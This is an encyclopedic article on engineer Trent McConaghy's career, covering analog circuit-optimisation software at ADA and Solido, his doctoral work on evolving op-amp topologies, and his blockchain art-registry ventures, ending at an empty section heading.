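# Trent McConaghy: career from analog circuit design to Ocean Protocol

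## Two software companies for analog chip design

Trent McConaghy is a Canadian engineer and entrepreneur who has worked on chip-design software, evolutionary computation and blockchains. He co-founded two companies that sold software to circuit designers, Analog Design Automation (ADA) and Solido Design Automation, and later co-founded Ocean Protocol, a blockchain project for sharing and selling data. He earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Saskatchewan, according to the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, and finished the engineering degree in 1999. As a student he did AI research for Canada's defence department, starting in 1997 according to his 2025 speaker biography, CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*. In a 2012 post on a chip designers' forum, *Solido Brainiac explains how the Solido 6 sigma yield claims work*, McConaghy mentioned that he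 had worked on battlefield radar.

The outline below mostly follows a biography he wrote in the first person for a conference, KuppingerCole's *Trent McConaghy*.

| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Starts AI research for the defence department |
| 1998–2004 | ADA; Synopsys buys its technology in February 2004 |
| 2004–2008 | Doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium |
| From 2004 | Solido; Siemens buys the company in 2017 |
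| 2013 | ascribe, a blockchain registry for digital art |
| 2015 | BigchainDB, a blockchain database |
| 2017 | Ocean Protocol |

Other records put the start of each company a year later, ADA in 1999 and Solido in 2005. Most of the conflict arises because McConaghy gives the years in which "we started work", before the companies were formed. The later date is better supported for Solido's founding. He and his co-founder Amit Gupta formed the company nearly a year after the ADA sale, according to Peiris's article for their old university, *U of S alumni success in electronic chip design attracts global giant*. A NewCities biography, *Trent McConaghy* (2019), says he co-founded Solido in 2004, which appears to repeat the earlier date.

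### Sizing a circuit by hand

Analog circuits, such as amplifiers, work with continuously varying voltages and currents rather than ones and zeros. Digital designers got software for their repetitive work well before analog designers did. In *One to watch*, an early ITBusiness.ca profile of ADA, Gupta said this was because analog tools have to handle a "whole spectrum of values", and therefore far more data.

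A designer first picks a topology, which is the set of components in the circuit and how they connect. The designer then does the sizing, choosing a width and length for every transistor and a value for every other component. To test a sizing, the designer runs a SPICE simulation, the standard numerical simulation of a circuit, checks the results, changes a few sizes and runs it again. Designers can't try every combination, because twenty transistors with two dimensions each and ten permitted values per dimension already make 10^40 of them.

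The goals also conflict. Pushing more current through an amplifier usually makes it faster but always uses more power. Longer transistors can raise its gain, but they take up more area and slow it down. Mehmet Cirit, an engineer who argued with McConaghy on the forum in 2012, gave the example of a wider transistor, which switches faster but has a bigger gate that puts a heavier load on the transistor driving it, slowing that transistor down.

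An evolutionary algorithm automates the loop. It starts with a population of candidate designs, say a hundred random sizings, simulates each one and discards the worse ones. It then makes new candidates by mixing values from two survivors (recombination) and changing a few values at random (mutation), simulates those, and repeats the process for many generations. The method needs only a score from the simulator, with no equations for the circuit, but it takes a very large number of simulations.

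### Analog Design Automation

ADA grew out of research at the University of Saskatchewan and later had its headquarters in Ottawa. It is unclear how many people founded it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Analog Design Automation, Inc* (2014) lists Gupta, Derek King and McConaghy. The IT History Society counts six engineers from the university but names only Glen Hertz, who is not among those three. Together, the two sources indicate at least four founders, and six is plausible.

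Its main product, Creative Genius, took a topology from the designer and searched for transistor sizes. Daniel Payne, a consultant who saw it demonstrated at a 2004 trade conference, described the procedure in DeepChip's collection of user comments, *Orora, ADA, CiraNova, Barcelona* (2005). The user set a minimum, maximum and step for each transistor's dimensions, and entered goals with a target and a priority. The software then ran simulations and reported candidates as it went. Payne called it a SPICE-based optimizer but did not name the search algorithm. It was likely evolutionary, because McConaghy has described his doctorate, which used evolutionary search, as an extension of the ADA work.

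Version 2.1 started at $77,000 and could handle up to 200 devices, 60 combinations of manufacturing and environmental conditions, and more than 30 performance goals, according to Electronic Design's *Analog/Mixed-Signal Optimization Tools Get Up To 10X Speed Bump*. A companion program, IP Explorer, let the designer compare the resulting trade-offs and steer the search while it ran. Payne reported that a 150-device circuit took a night on ten processors.

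The most detailed user report came from Mike Carter of Potentia Semiconductor, whose team had used the tool for about 15 months. He found it valuable for handling "corners", the extreme combinations of manufacturing quality, temperature and supply voltage at which a circuit must still work. Potentia checked more than 150 of them. Carter wrote that a designer working by hand gets decent performance at typical conditions fairly soon, then spends a very long time trying to maintain it under all the other conditions. The optimizer took over this second task, but the designer still had to choose the topology, set sensible goals, build the test benches that measure them, and judge the results.

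Carter was sympathetic to ADA. Potentia tested early releases for the company, and Synopsys quoted him when it announced the purchase. Two anonymous engineers in the same collection dismissed the whole class of tools, and one called analog synthesis "still pretty useless". Gary Smith, an analyst at Gartner Dataquest, told ITBusiness.ca that the world had only 2,000 to 4,000 analog engineers, too few to support a big business.

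Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software and an early investor in ADA, agreed on 28 January 2004 to buy substantially all of ADA's assets. In the announcement, Synopsys (2004) did not disclose the terms but said it planned to integrate the optimizer closely with its own simulator, HSPICE. It renamed Creative Genius "Circuit Explorer". Synopsys later reported in its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2004, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, that the total consideration for ADA's technology was US$12.2 million.

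According to the IT History Society, ADA raised $500,000 in a seed round in 1999, $8 million in November 2000 and another $8 million in January 2003, as well as a $100,000 research grant. Gupta mentioned only one sum of $8 million in his interview for *Solido's Recipe* (Aycinena, 2017). The society does not give the currency. If the $16.5 million from investors was in US dollars, the sale price of US$12.2 million was about three-quarters of it. If it was in Canadian dollars, the two sums were nearly equal, since the price was worth about C$16.2 million at the exchange rate of early 2004. The stated price also includes some of Synopsys' own legal and accounting costs, which came to $4.3 million across ADA and two other acquisitions. ADA found a buyer and some satisfied users, but the price did not exceed the money raised in either case.

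### Solido and the one-in-a-billion failure

Gupta became chief executive of the next company, Solido, and McConaghy became its chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, depending on the biography. Solido launched publicly in June 2006 and had raised $2.5 million from investors by that September, as siliconindia's *Solido raises $2.5 M* (2006) reported. It worked on the differences between transistors, a problem that Carter's corners had only partly covered. No two transistors on a chip are identical, and the same small irregularities matter more as transistors shrink.

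Chip factories give customers statistical models of this variation. For each transistor, a model describes how properties such as oxide thickness and effective width vary around their intended values. McConaghy's rule of thumb was at least ten such variables per device, so a memory cell of six transistors has about 60 and a large amplifier of 100 devices has about 1,000. Designers know the spread of these inputs and want the spread of outputs such as delay or current, but they need SPICE to calculate the outputs from the inputs. They usually use Monte Carlo sampling, in which they draw random values for all the variables, simulate the circuit, and repeat until the outputs show a distribution.

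This is practical for most analog circuits. *Variation-Aware Design of Custom Integrated Circuits*, Solido's field guide by McConaghy, Breen, Dyck and Gupta (2012, usually dated 2013), sets the target for typical analog and radio circuits at two to three sigma, a yield of 95 to 99.86 percent. (Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) It recommends extracting a few statistical corners at the target sigma, sizing the circuit against only those corners, and then sampling until the confidence interval is narrow enough to confirm the yield.

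Memory is much harder, because a chip repeats the same cell millions of times. If one cell fails with probability p, an array of N cells without spares works with probability (1 − p)^N. At six sigma, p is about one in a billion. An array of a million such cells has a 99.9 percent chance of working, but an array of a billion has only a 37 percent chance. In *Solido's new brainiac, Jeff Dyck, calls out CDNS HSMC attack blog*, Dyck (2016) wrote that a one-gigabit memory requires 6.5 sigma for a 95 percent yield.

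Plain sampling needs billions of tries to find a one-in-a-billion failure. McConaghy assumed five billion samples, enough to expect about five failures, and calculated that at one second per simulation they would take 159 years. Nearly all of that time would go to running SPICE rather than drawing the random numbers, and nearly all the simulations would be of cells that work.

Solido's method, High-Sigma Monte Carlo, keeps the billions of samples and skips most of the simulations. Dyck, who worked on the product with McConaghy, described a run that looks for the lowest read current of a memory cell:

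1. Generate 10 billion random samples of the cell's variables without simulating any.
2. Simulate in SPICE the 1,000 samples whose variables lie farthest from their intended values, as a basis for the model.
3. Fit a model to those results that predicts which samples will have a lower current than others.
4. Sort all 10 billion samples by that prediction, worst first.
5. Simulate the 250 at the head of the queue.
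6. Refit the model with the new results, sort everything again, and simulate the next 250.
7. Stop, and read the tail of the distribution from the simulated values.

The total is 1,500 simulations, which take about eight minutes with 15 copies of the simulator running in parallel. About ten of the 10 billion samples should lie beyond the six-sigma point, so the designer wants roughly the tenth-worst current.

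The model in step 3 only has to rank the bad samples near the front. It does not have to predict the current accurately, because every current in the final answer comes from SPICE. Dyck wrote that the model could misplace a sample by fifty or even a hundred positions and still succeed. The method also does not assume that failures come from extreme inputs. Cirit had objected that the worst delay may occur near the middle of a variable's range. McConaghy agreed and answered that the software ranks samples by predicted output, wherever they lie in the input space.

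Older shortcuts, such as simulating perhaps 100,000 samples and extrapolating the curve, were riskier. *User verifies 6-sigma SRAM with Synopsys HSPICE and Solido* (The Watcher, 2011), written by an anonymous forum contributor, describes a case presented by Mohamed Abu-Rahma of Qualcomm in which extrapolation gave the wrong answer. It predicted that a 28-nanometre memory cell would meet a write time of 500 picoseconds at six sigma. Solido's tool, which ranked a billion samples in three hours, estimated 5.38 sigma. The design needed 5.8, so the cell would have failed roughly eleven times as often as the target allowed. Qualcomm lengthened the write time to 650 picoseconds.

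Another customer, the Japanese memory designer NSCore, simulated 1,000 of 623 million samples of a sense amplifier, the circuit that reads a memory cell. Those 1,000 included 217 failures, all found within the first 270 simulations, wrote Noda (2013) in *Solido HSMC and Synopsys HSPICE to design a CMOS memory sense amp*. The run took under eight minutes, whereas simulating the full set would have taken nearly nine years. NSCore did not simulate the other 622,999,000 samples, and the claim that they contain no failures rests on the software's ranking.

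*MunEDA mocks both Solido HSMC and Cadence SSS for lame Monte Carlo* (Pronath, 2017), a rival's critique, challenged that point by constructing a function with two separate regions of failure and a model that had missed one of them. The first 500 ranked results looked perfect, with the steady trend that Solido had told its users to watch for as a sign that the ranking worked. But the estimated failure rate was 24 in a million, when the true rate was 248 in a million. The missing failures only began to appear about 200,000 simulations later.

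Pronath worked for a competitor and built the example to fail, but it is a valid counterexample to Dyck's statement that the tool "never reports a bad answer". A smooth trend among the simulated samples cannot reveal a cluster of failures that the model has ranked near the end. McConaghy had compared the ranking with a full simulation of 1.5 million samples for one memory cell, and the ranking worked there. That is good evidence that it works for similar circuits, but weaker evidence for circuits that can fail in several unrelated ways. Pronath granted that the competing methods give almost the same results in practice, and that engineers can test a memory cell's failure modes one at a time. He also traced the idea of simulating only a model-selected part of a huge sample to a 2007 paper by Amit Singhee and Rob Rutenbar.

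### The Siemens purchase and the claim about most chips

On 20 November 2017 Siemens agreed to buy Solido. By then more than 40 major companies were using its software in production, according to EP&T Magazine's *Siemens acquires Solido Design Automation* (2017), and Gupta had told Aycinena that summer that it had over 2,000 individual users. Neither side disclosed the price. MacPherson (2017) reported in *Massive European Conglomerate Acquires Saskatoon-based Computer Chip Developer* that one anonymous source who knew the company told the Saskatoon StarPhoenix it was probably the largest single technology deal in the province's history. The same article mentions a deal of up to $200 million for the delivery company SkipTheDishes, so if the source was right, Solido sold for many times what ADA had.

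Siemens kept the Saskatoon office but renamed the company Siemens EDA, and only the products still carry the Solido name. According to the radio station 620 CKRM, Gupta is now a vice-president of its chip-design division, and the office sells entirely to customers abroad. The provincial agency Innovation Saskatchewan reports in *Siemens EDA Helps Usher in New Era of Innovation in Saskatchewan* that the office's revenue has grown more than tenfold since the sale. The product line began with variation analysis and now includes circuit simulators, which Siemens sells as Solido Sim.

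Memory remains a main use of the software. Siemens' recent white paper *Verifying SRAM yield inclusive of rare and random defects* reports that the number of failing memory bits on real wafers differed widely from the number expected from ordinary device variation. The cause was a rare defect that the variation models had left out. Cirit had warned in 2012 that such models might be unreliable far from the centre of the distribution, and McConaghy had replied that good modern models had solved the problem. The white paper suggests he was somewhat too confident. The software can only find failures that the factory's model allows for, however well it ranks its samples.

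In his KuppingerCole biography, McConaghy writes that Solido software "is used for most modern chip designs". Gupta told Peiris in 2017 that it helped make "every modern chip for every modern device". Neither man gave a count of designs, and both had a stake in the company's reputation. Synopsys and Cadence, the other big suppliers, sell competing tools. Synopsys advertises machine-learning analysis from four to six sigma, and Cadence offers the method Varghese describes in *Accelerating Monte Carlo Simulations for Faster Statistical Variation Analysis*.

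The claim is plausible if it means that most modern chips contain some part that an engineer checked with Solido, though nobody has published the figures to establish this. Solido's customers included chip factories and firms that license ready-made circuit blocks, and a memory cell or logic gate that one of them checks with Solido then goes into the chips of many other companies. Parts from forty such customers could end up in a large share of the world's advanced chips. The evidence does not support the much stronger claim that most chip designers use Solido. McConaghy's 2025 CoinDesk biography uses the more careful wording "broadly used" and gives Apple, Nvidia and TSMC as examples.

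The date McConaghy himself left Solido is uncertain, and neither of those biographies gives it. He was still answering technical questions for the company in October 2013 (McConaghy, 2013), when he had already begun work on ascribe. Dyck, rather than McConaghy, wrote the reply when Cadence criticized the sampling method in 2016.

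## The Leuven doctorate on evolving analog circuits

ADA's optimizer could size a circuit, but an engineer still had to choose the topology. In an ADA patent application, *Method of multi-topology optimization*, McConaghy and Ivanov (2003) had proposed software that would choose among known topologies in a database during sizing. McConaghy took the idea much further in his 2004–2008 doctorate at KU Leuven under Georges Gielen, a professor of electrical engineering. As the title of his thesis, *Variation-aware structural synthesis and knowledge extraction of analog circuits*, suggests, he wanted software that would design robust circuits and also help engineers understand them.

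### Why engineers distrusted evolved circuits

Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm that can change the structure of a candidate as well as the numbers in it. The computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues used it to evolve circuits from individual components, and by 2003 they had several designs good enough to patent. Yet no chip company used the method to design topologies. In 2005, McConaghy and Gielen tried to explain why in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*.

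Their answer was mostly about risk. The masks for making a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and if the chip fails, the company has to buy new ones and reaches the market late. Engineers therefore prefer topologies that have already worked through several generations of manufacturing. These topologies are designed to tolerate manufacturing variation. A resistor's value can differ by 10 to 20 percent between chips, but two matched devices on the same chip usually differ by only 1 or 2 percent, so designers make an amplifier's gain depend on the ratio between two transistors, which cancels most of the error.

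Nothing steers an evolutionary search toward such precautions unless its goals reward them. McConaghy and Gielen described circuits that "cheat", scoring well in simulation but proving useless on inspection. One example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. An engineer can add a constraint against each trick, but only after discovering it, and must then rerun the search. Letting the search choose the topology freely allows many more tricks, and can also lead it into operating conditions where SPICE's transistor models are inaccurate.

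Computing time was another obstacle. McConaghy and Gielen assumed a search through 100 million designs, which they considered typical for a harder problem. They allowed one minute per simulation, eight combinations of environmental conditions, ten random manufacturing samples, and a factor of ten for the stray electrical effects of the physical layout. The search would take 152 years on 1,000 computers. They did not expect faster processors to solve the problem, because each new generation of chips also needs more detailed simulation.

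### MOJITO's library of blocks

MOJITO, the main system from the doctorate, assembles circuits only from blocks that analog designers already know. The fullest description is in Solido Design Automation's *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, McConaghy's 2009 patent application. An atomic block is a single component, such as a transistor or capacitor. A compound block joins several smaller blocks with fixed connections. A flexible block holds two or more alternatives, and a choice variable determines which one goes into the circuit. Every combination of choices gives a complete circuit with sensible connections.

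The number of possible topologies grows quickly as options are added to a library. Suppose a small library offers two inputs and three loads for an amplifier's first stage, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 versions, and two inputs and two loads for the second stage, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. If the amplifier can have one or two stages, the library contains 6 + (6 × 4) = 30 topologies. Adding one more load to the first stage raises the total to 8 + (8 × 4) = 40.

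The general rule is to multiply the counts inside a compound block and add those inside a flexible block. But some choices must match. A current mirror, which copies a current from one branch to another, needs two transistors of the same type, so it has two versions rather than four.

The real library was for operational amplifiers, or op-amps, a standard part of many analog circuits. In *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007) searched 3,528 one- and two-stage designs, about fifty times as many as earlier libraries of trusted circuits offered. Adding a symmetrical type of amplifier raised the count to 101,904. The larger library needed only 30 basic blocks, according to the publisher's description of *Variation-Aware Analog Structural Synthesis*, the book that came out of the doctorate.

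### How the search works

MOJITO chooses the topology and the sizes together, using 50 variables for the smaller library. The search goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw random topologies from the library, giving each one the same chance.
2. Adjust the sizes of each candidate until it passes a set of quick formula checks, then a simulation of its transistors' operating conditions, and finally some minimum performance limits.
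3. Simulate the candidates in SPICE and score them on every objective, such as gain and power.
4. Favour candidates that no other candidate beats. One design beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.
5. Create new candidates by swapping all the settings of a whole block between two parents and by changing some settings at random. If a random change leaves the circuit the same, try another.
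6. Repeat for many generations, keeping young candidates in separate layers from old ones.
7. Return all the unbeaten designs as a set of trade-offs.

The first two steps solved problems that appeared in early runs. The software was drawing one-stage amplifiers as often as two-stage ones, although the library contained far more two-stage designs. The complicated amplifiers also died out within a few generations, because they had more sizes to get right and started with much worse scores. McConaghy solved this by making each candidate nearly workable before it competed. This took less than ten minutes per circuit on one computer, partly because the formula checks could reject thousands of poor sizings without a simulation.

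The age layers in step 6 serve a similar purpose by giving new topologies time to improve before they compete with designs the software has refined for many generations.

The search also works with currents and voltages instead of transistor widths, since these have a simpler relationship to performance. It looks up the corresponding widths in a table that McConaghy built in advance by simulating 350,000 operating points for each type of transistor.

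### What MOJITO found

With a 1.8-volt supply, an amplifier needs n-type input transistors if its input sits at 1.5 volts and p-type if it sits at 0.3 volts. Either type works at 0.9 volts. Solido Design Automation presents three runs at these input voltages, where the answer was partly known, as its check that MOJITO can find the right topologies. Each run took about five days on a single processor core.

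A larger run had five objectives: gain, bandwidth, power, slew rate (how fast the output can change) and dynamic range. It took 12 hours on 30 cores and returned 1,576 designs, which used only 15 of the 3,528 topologies. McConaghy found this reassuring, because many designers believe a couple of dozen op-amp topologies are enough for most purposes.

He then used the 1,576 designs to build a decision tree that leads from a specification to a topology. The tree branches first on gain, leading to one stage where low gain is enough and two stages where the specification requires more. Earlier researchers had written such trees by hand over weeks or months, and the rules went out of date when the manufacturing process changed. Rerunning MOJITO can produce a new tree.

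In *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011) extended the experiments to more than 100,000 topologies. They called the results "human-competitive", meaning comparable to designs by human experts, and reported that MOJITO was orders of magnitude faster than systems that evolve circuits from individual components.

The speed claim is easy to believe. Even without the allowances for variation and layout, the 100 million simulations in the 2005 estimate would take one computer 190 years, while the five-objective run used 15 days of processor time. The two calculations assume different circuits and machines, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The quality claim is harder to assess because MOJITO measures performance in SPICE simulations, and McConaghy and Gielen had written that evolved circuits would ultimately have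 to work as chips.

### Structural homotopy

The runs above tested circuits under nominal conditions, without manufacturing variation. Testing every candidate at many corners would require many times more simulations, most of them on designs that were poor anyway.

Homotopy is a common way to approach a hard problem. One solves an easy version, then makes it slightly harder and adjusts the solution, repeating this until one reaches the original problem. The search can get stuck early with a design that suits the easy version and can't be repaired later. Structural homotopy avoids this by working on the easy and hard versions at the same time.

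Suppose a bottom layer tests each candidate at one corner, a middle layer at five and a top layer at 25. A budget of 1,000 simulations covers 1,000 candidates at the bottom but only 40 at the top. New random designs enter at the bottom, and the good ones move up to stricter tests. If a promising topology fails at the top, newer alternatives are still moving up through the layers.

*Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (2009) describes MOJITO-R, which adds this method to the topology search and treats yield as another objective alongside power, area and performance. A test run returned 78,643 Pareto-optimal designs across 982 sized topologies.

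Finding 982 topologies is much less reassuring than finding 15. The extra objectives partly explain the increase, since each one gives more topologies a chance to be best at something. Many of the 982 may also be minor variants of each other. But the larger number weakens the earlier argument that MOJITO's results match the designers' belief that a couple of dozen topologies are useful, and it makes a tool such as the decision tree more necessary.

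### CAFFEINE

Engineers also trust a circuit more when they have equations for its behaviour. They usually derive these by hand, using approximations that may be 20 to 50 percent off. McConaghy, Eeckelaert and Gielen evolved formulas directly from SPICE results in *CAFFEINE* (2007), which they first presented at a conference in 2005.

Ordinary genetic programming can do this, but it tends to produce formulas that fill a page. CAFFEINE restricts their form with a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions. Every formula is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms. Each term is a product of design variables raised to whole-number powers, functions such as logarithms, or both. A function may contain another weighted sum of the same kind, and so on. The software evolves the terms and calculates their weights by least squares, the standard method of fitting a sum to data.

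The search minimizes both error and complexity. Each term adds 10 points to the complexity score, plus one for every node in its expression tree and a quarter of a point for every unit of exponent. The search produces formulas ranging from a bare constant to long, accurate expressions, and the engineer can decide how much detail is useful.

McConaghy and his co-authors tested CAFFEINE on a transconductance amplifier, which turns an input voltage into an output current. They varied 13 currents and voltages to produce 243 training samples, which took about four minutes to simulate, and used another 243 samples for testing. They then evolved formulas for six performance measures, at about 12 hours each. One of them was phase margin, which indicates how safely an amplifier avoids oscillation:

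phase margin = 90.5 + 190.6 × (id1 / vsg1) + 22.2 × (id2 / vds2)

Here id1 and id2 are the currents through two pairs of transistors, and vsg1 and vds2 are voltages across them. The formula leaves out nine of the 13 variables, so an engineer can see at once which transistors to look at. Shorter and longer versions were also available:

| Formula for phase margin | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
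| Constant (90.2) | 15.4% | 3.98% |
| Constant and two terms, as above | 10.0% | 3.68% |
| Constant and eleven terms | 3.9% | 2.41% |

Unusually, the test errors were lower than the training errors. McConaghy and colleagues explained that the training samples lay at the edges of the design region and the test samples well inside it. The test therefore measured only how well a formula predicts values between known points. The test was also easy for phase margin, where a constant did almost as well as the two-term formula.

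The comparison with posynomials, which are sums of terms with positive coefficients, is better evidence. Other Leuven researchers had fitted posynomials to the same simulation data. For each performance measure, McConaghy and his co-authors chose a CAFFEINE formula with about the same training error as the posynomial and compared the test errors. CAFFEINE's test error was two to five times lower for five of the six measures. For the sixth, offset voltage, the posynomial's error was 0.8 percent and CAFFEINE's was 0.95 percent. The posynomials also had dozens of terms, which made them harder to read.

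CAFFEINE's main weakness was that it was slow. McConaghy judged that it would be very slow on the 50 variables and roughly 1,500 designs from MOJITO, so he used a method based on decision trees to estimate how much each variable mattered. He still used CAFFEINE to relate the five objectives to one another, which took about ten minutes. A linear function of gain predicted the amplifier's bandwidth with less than 9 percent error. Reducing the error to about 4 percent required a more complex formula that included slew rate.

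### The 2009 book

*Variation-Aware Analog Structural Synthesis* (2009), by McConaghy, Pieter Palmers, Peng Gao, Michiel Steyaert and Gielen, combines the doctoral research of McConaghy and Palmers. The book presents the tools as parts of one design process and adds several beyond those in the papers on MOJITO and CAFFEINE. SANGRIA applies structural homotopy to a circuit with a fixed topology. It reduces the number of simulations needed by fitting fast approximate models to earlier results.

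MOJITO-N lets the search use structures outside the library. It rewards a new structure only if the structure improves performance, and it records each one so an engineer can see exactly which part of a circuit is unfamiliar.

The most unusual addition is ISCLEs, which builds a circuit out of many small, poor ones. The idea comes from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines weak predictors into a strong one. The software evolves a tiny circuit whose output roughly follows the desired signal, adds a tenth of that output to the total, and evolves the next circuit to correct the remaining error. The small circuits use transistors nearly as small as those in digital chips, so they should shrink with each new manufacturing process.

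In one test, ISCLEs designed a three-bit analog-to-digital converter in two days, with an effective resolution of 2.78 bits. By Solido Design Automation's own rough estimates, the converter needed up to 14 times the area of a conventional one in a 180-nanometre process and up to 12.5 times in a 90-nanometre process. At that rate, it would take many process generations to close the gap.

Springer claims on its page for the book that nearly every tool is the first of its kind. John Rieffel reviewed the book favourably in 2011 but recommended it mainly to experts in industrial circuit design who were looking for new tools.

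### The cost of supplying the blocks

MOJITO's main limit is that someone has to supply the blocks and specify how they may fit together. The system can't find a useful circuit that its library leaves out, and a library for op-amps doesn't help with other types of circuit. Even MOJITO-N is for problems that analog designers have already worked on.

McConaghy replies that the library earns the engineers' trust because they recognize every part of the result and don't have to work out why a strange circuit appears to function. He also argues that the library takes modest effort. The blocks come from textbooks, an expert defines them once for each type of circuit, and they remain valid when the manufacturing process changes. Some earlier systems that produced trusted circuits needed new rules for every process, which took weeks or months to write.

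This is a good answer, but his phrase "trustworthy by construction" is too strong. Familiar blocks make a circuit understandable, but they don't ensure that it works, as the badly performing amplifiers in his early runs showed. A new combination of blocks also lacks the record of successful manufacture that he and Gielen had cited as a reason to trust old topologies. An engineer still has to review the circuits, although MOJITO makes that much easier.

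Abel and Graeb (2021) wrote in *FUBOCO* that automatic topology design had attracted little attention from industry. They argued that a company typically has 20 to 30 op-amp designs, and an experienced designer can pick one instantly. Systems that combine small modules, by contrast, generate many circuits that no designer would have considered. Their own system also builds op-amps, up to 3,912 of them, from known blocks, but it uses equations instead of simulations and abandons unpromising designs early. Solido obtained the patent for McConaghy's method in May 2013, but the products that made the company successful analyse circuits whose topology an engineer has already chosen.

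*SPECS* (Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026) does without a block library. It starts from single components and evolves their connections and sizes together, with wiring rules that prevent loose ends. Like MOJITO, it protects new designs from early competition, but it groups them by similarity instead of age. It outperformed the methods the researchers compared it with on circuits that calculate squares, cubes, square roots and cube roots. These are much narrower tasks than designing an amplifier for manufacture.

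Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *AnalogToBi* that systems with predefined candidates can never produce anything outside that set. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 2,165 existing circuits of 15 types. The model generates a circuit one component and connection at a time, and a grammar blocks any step that would break the wiring rules. Of the circuits it generated, 97.8 percent were valid and 92.1 percent had topologies absent from the training data.

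"Valid" here means only that the circuit converts into a SPICE file without errors, a much weaker guarantee than MOJITO's familiar blocks provide. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a circuit may not work, and they picked promising ones by hand before simulating them. One was an op-amp that performed far better than the best example from an earlier system of the same kind. Their approach can therefore find good circuits that no one put in a library, but an engineer has to do more sorting afterwards.

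## Blockchain ventures for art, records and data

In 2013 McConaghy began moving from chips to blockchains, shared records that many computers keep so that no single party can rewrite them. Over the next four years he co-founded ascribe for digital art, BigchainDB for general records and Ocean Protocol for datasets. Bruce Pon co-founded all three and was chief executive of ascribe and BigchainDB, while McConaghy led the technical work. McConaghy's wife, the art curator Masha McConaghy, co-founded ascribe and BigchainDB.

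### What a blockchain record can prove

To record an image on Bitcoin's blockchain, an artist uses software that runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. The blockchain stores the code with a date, so anyone who has the file can later recompute the code and confirm that the file existed by that date. McConaghy and Holtzman (2015), in *Towards An Ownership Layer for the Internet*, compared this to artists mailing themselves a USB stick and keeping the envelope sealed.

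The record can also show who controls an entry. Sending anything from a Bitcoin address requires its private key, a secret number. A transfer therefore proves that somebody with the key approved it, but not that this person made the image or had any right to sell it. A thief who registers a stolen image first will have the earliest record.

Many countries require a written document to transfer copyright, so a buyer may receive the token without the copyright, as Bodó, Gervais and Quintais pointed out in *Blockchain and smart contracts* (2018). Sales made outside the blockchain also leave its records out of date. Because copyright is national, an author gets separate rights in each of 176 countries. If the author can sell about ten rights separately in each country, a single work has 1,760 legal titles. Bodó, Gervais and Quintais concluded that a registry is useful only if its information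 is authoritative, which usually requires a trusted body to maintain it.

A New York case tested whether owning a blockchain record of an artwork gives the owner a claim to the artwork itself. In May 2014 the artist Kevin McCoy recorded *Quantum*, a pulsating digital octagon, on Namecoin, an offshoot of Bitcoin whose entries expire unless the holder renews them. McCoy's entry lapsed in January 2015, and a company called Free Holdings claimed it in April 2021. Shortly afterwards, McCoy made a new token for *Quantum* on another blockchain, Ethereum, and Sotheby's sold it for $1.47 million. Free Holdings sued McCoy and Sotheby's and lost in March 2023. According to *Ownership Claims over Auction of the First NFT*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, the court accepted that the company had an interest in the Namecoin entry but found that this gave it no claim to the artwork or the proceeds.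 Free Holdings appealed, and a New York State court document shows that it also sued McCoy in state court for breach of contract.

### Selling a screensaver through ascribe

Collectors of digital art had little to take home, so artists had tried selling signed USB sticks, and some had put a video in a recorder and glued the lid shut. ascribe, where McConaghy was chief technology officer, offered artists a public register of ownership, with standard legal terms that a buyer and seller could use without a lawyer. In a statement for W3C's *Attribution, Licensing and Archival of the Cultural Commons* (2016), he listed his work as system design, the Bitcoin integration and protocol, programming and project management.

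One of the first works to go through the system was *Event Listeners*, a 2015 screensaver by the Dutch artist Harm van den Dorpel, in 100 numbered editions. McConaghy and Holtzman's paper describes how ascribe handled such a work:

1. ascribe computes a hash from the file, the artist's name, the title and the year.
2. It sends a Bitcoin transaction with one output for the hash and one for each edition. Each edition gets its own address, which stays its serial number for good.
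3. The same transaction carries the word "register" and returns the unspent money to ascribe.
4. When the artist sells an edition, a second transaction moves a small amount of bitcoin from that edition's address to the buyer's, with the word "transfer".

A work with three editions needs six outputs in the first transaction, so 100 editions would need 103. Anyone who knows one of the addresses can follow the payments back to the registration and forward to the present holder. The blockchain records only addresses, so owners stay anonymous unless they choose to identify themselves.

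The MAK, a museum of applied arts in Vienna, bought 20 of the 100 editions of van den Dorpel's screensaver so that it could lend out several at once. It paid in bitcoin, and Vice reported that it was the first museum to buy art that way. One edition came up for auction at Phillips in 2022, according to Le Random's *Event Listeners*. The screensaver now also has an Ethereum version.

ascribe wrote its own protocol, SPOOL, because the existing ones treated ten prints as ten interchangeable units, like coins. Collectors care whether they have print 1 or print 2. The older protocols also had no way to record a loan, a rental or a consignment to a gallery.

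McConaghy and Holtzman wrote that "Code is not law; the blockchain is not law; law is law." The buyer's rights came from ascribe's terms of service, which both parties had accepted, and the blockchain supplied dated evidence. The number of editions was also a promise, and Greg McMullen, ascribe's policy chief, said in Brave New Coin's *Ascribe Is Giving Away Artwork Recorded In Bitcoin's Blockchain* that buyers could enforce it as a contract if the artist issued more.

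To deal with copying, ascribe's search engine would crawl the web, use machine learning to find images similar to a registered one, and report them to the owner, who could then ask for a fee, demand removal or do nothing. ascribe would also use the search to warn existing owners when somebody registered a similar work. Hashes alone could not catch altered copies, because changing one pixel of an image gives it a new hash. But the search could only find a conflict if the original was already registered.

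Anderson (2018) argued in *The Missing Link Between Blockchain and Copyright* that ascribe misled creators and violated the US Copyright Act by offering registration and protection without legal authority. She had a good point about the word "registration", because American creators generally have to register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement, and an entry on the Bitcoin blockchain doesn't count. Her criticism is weaker against the basic service, since a contract between an artist and a buyer needs no government registry.

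### Was ascribe an early NFT platform?

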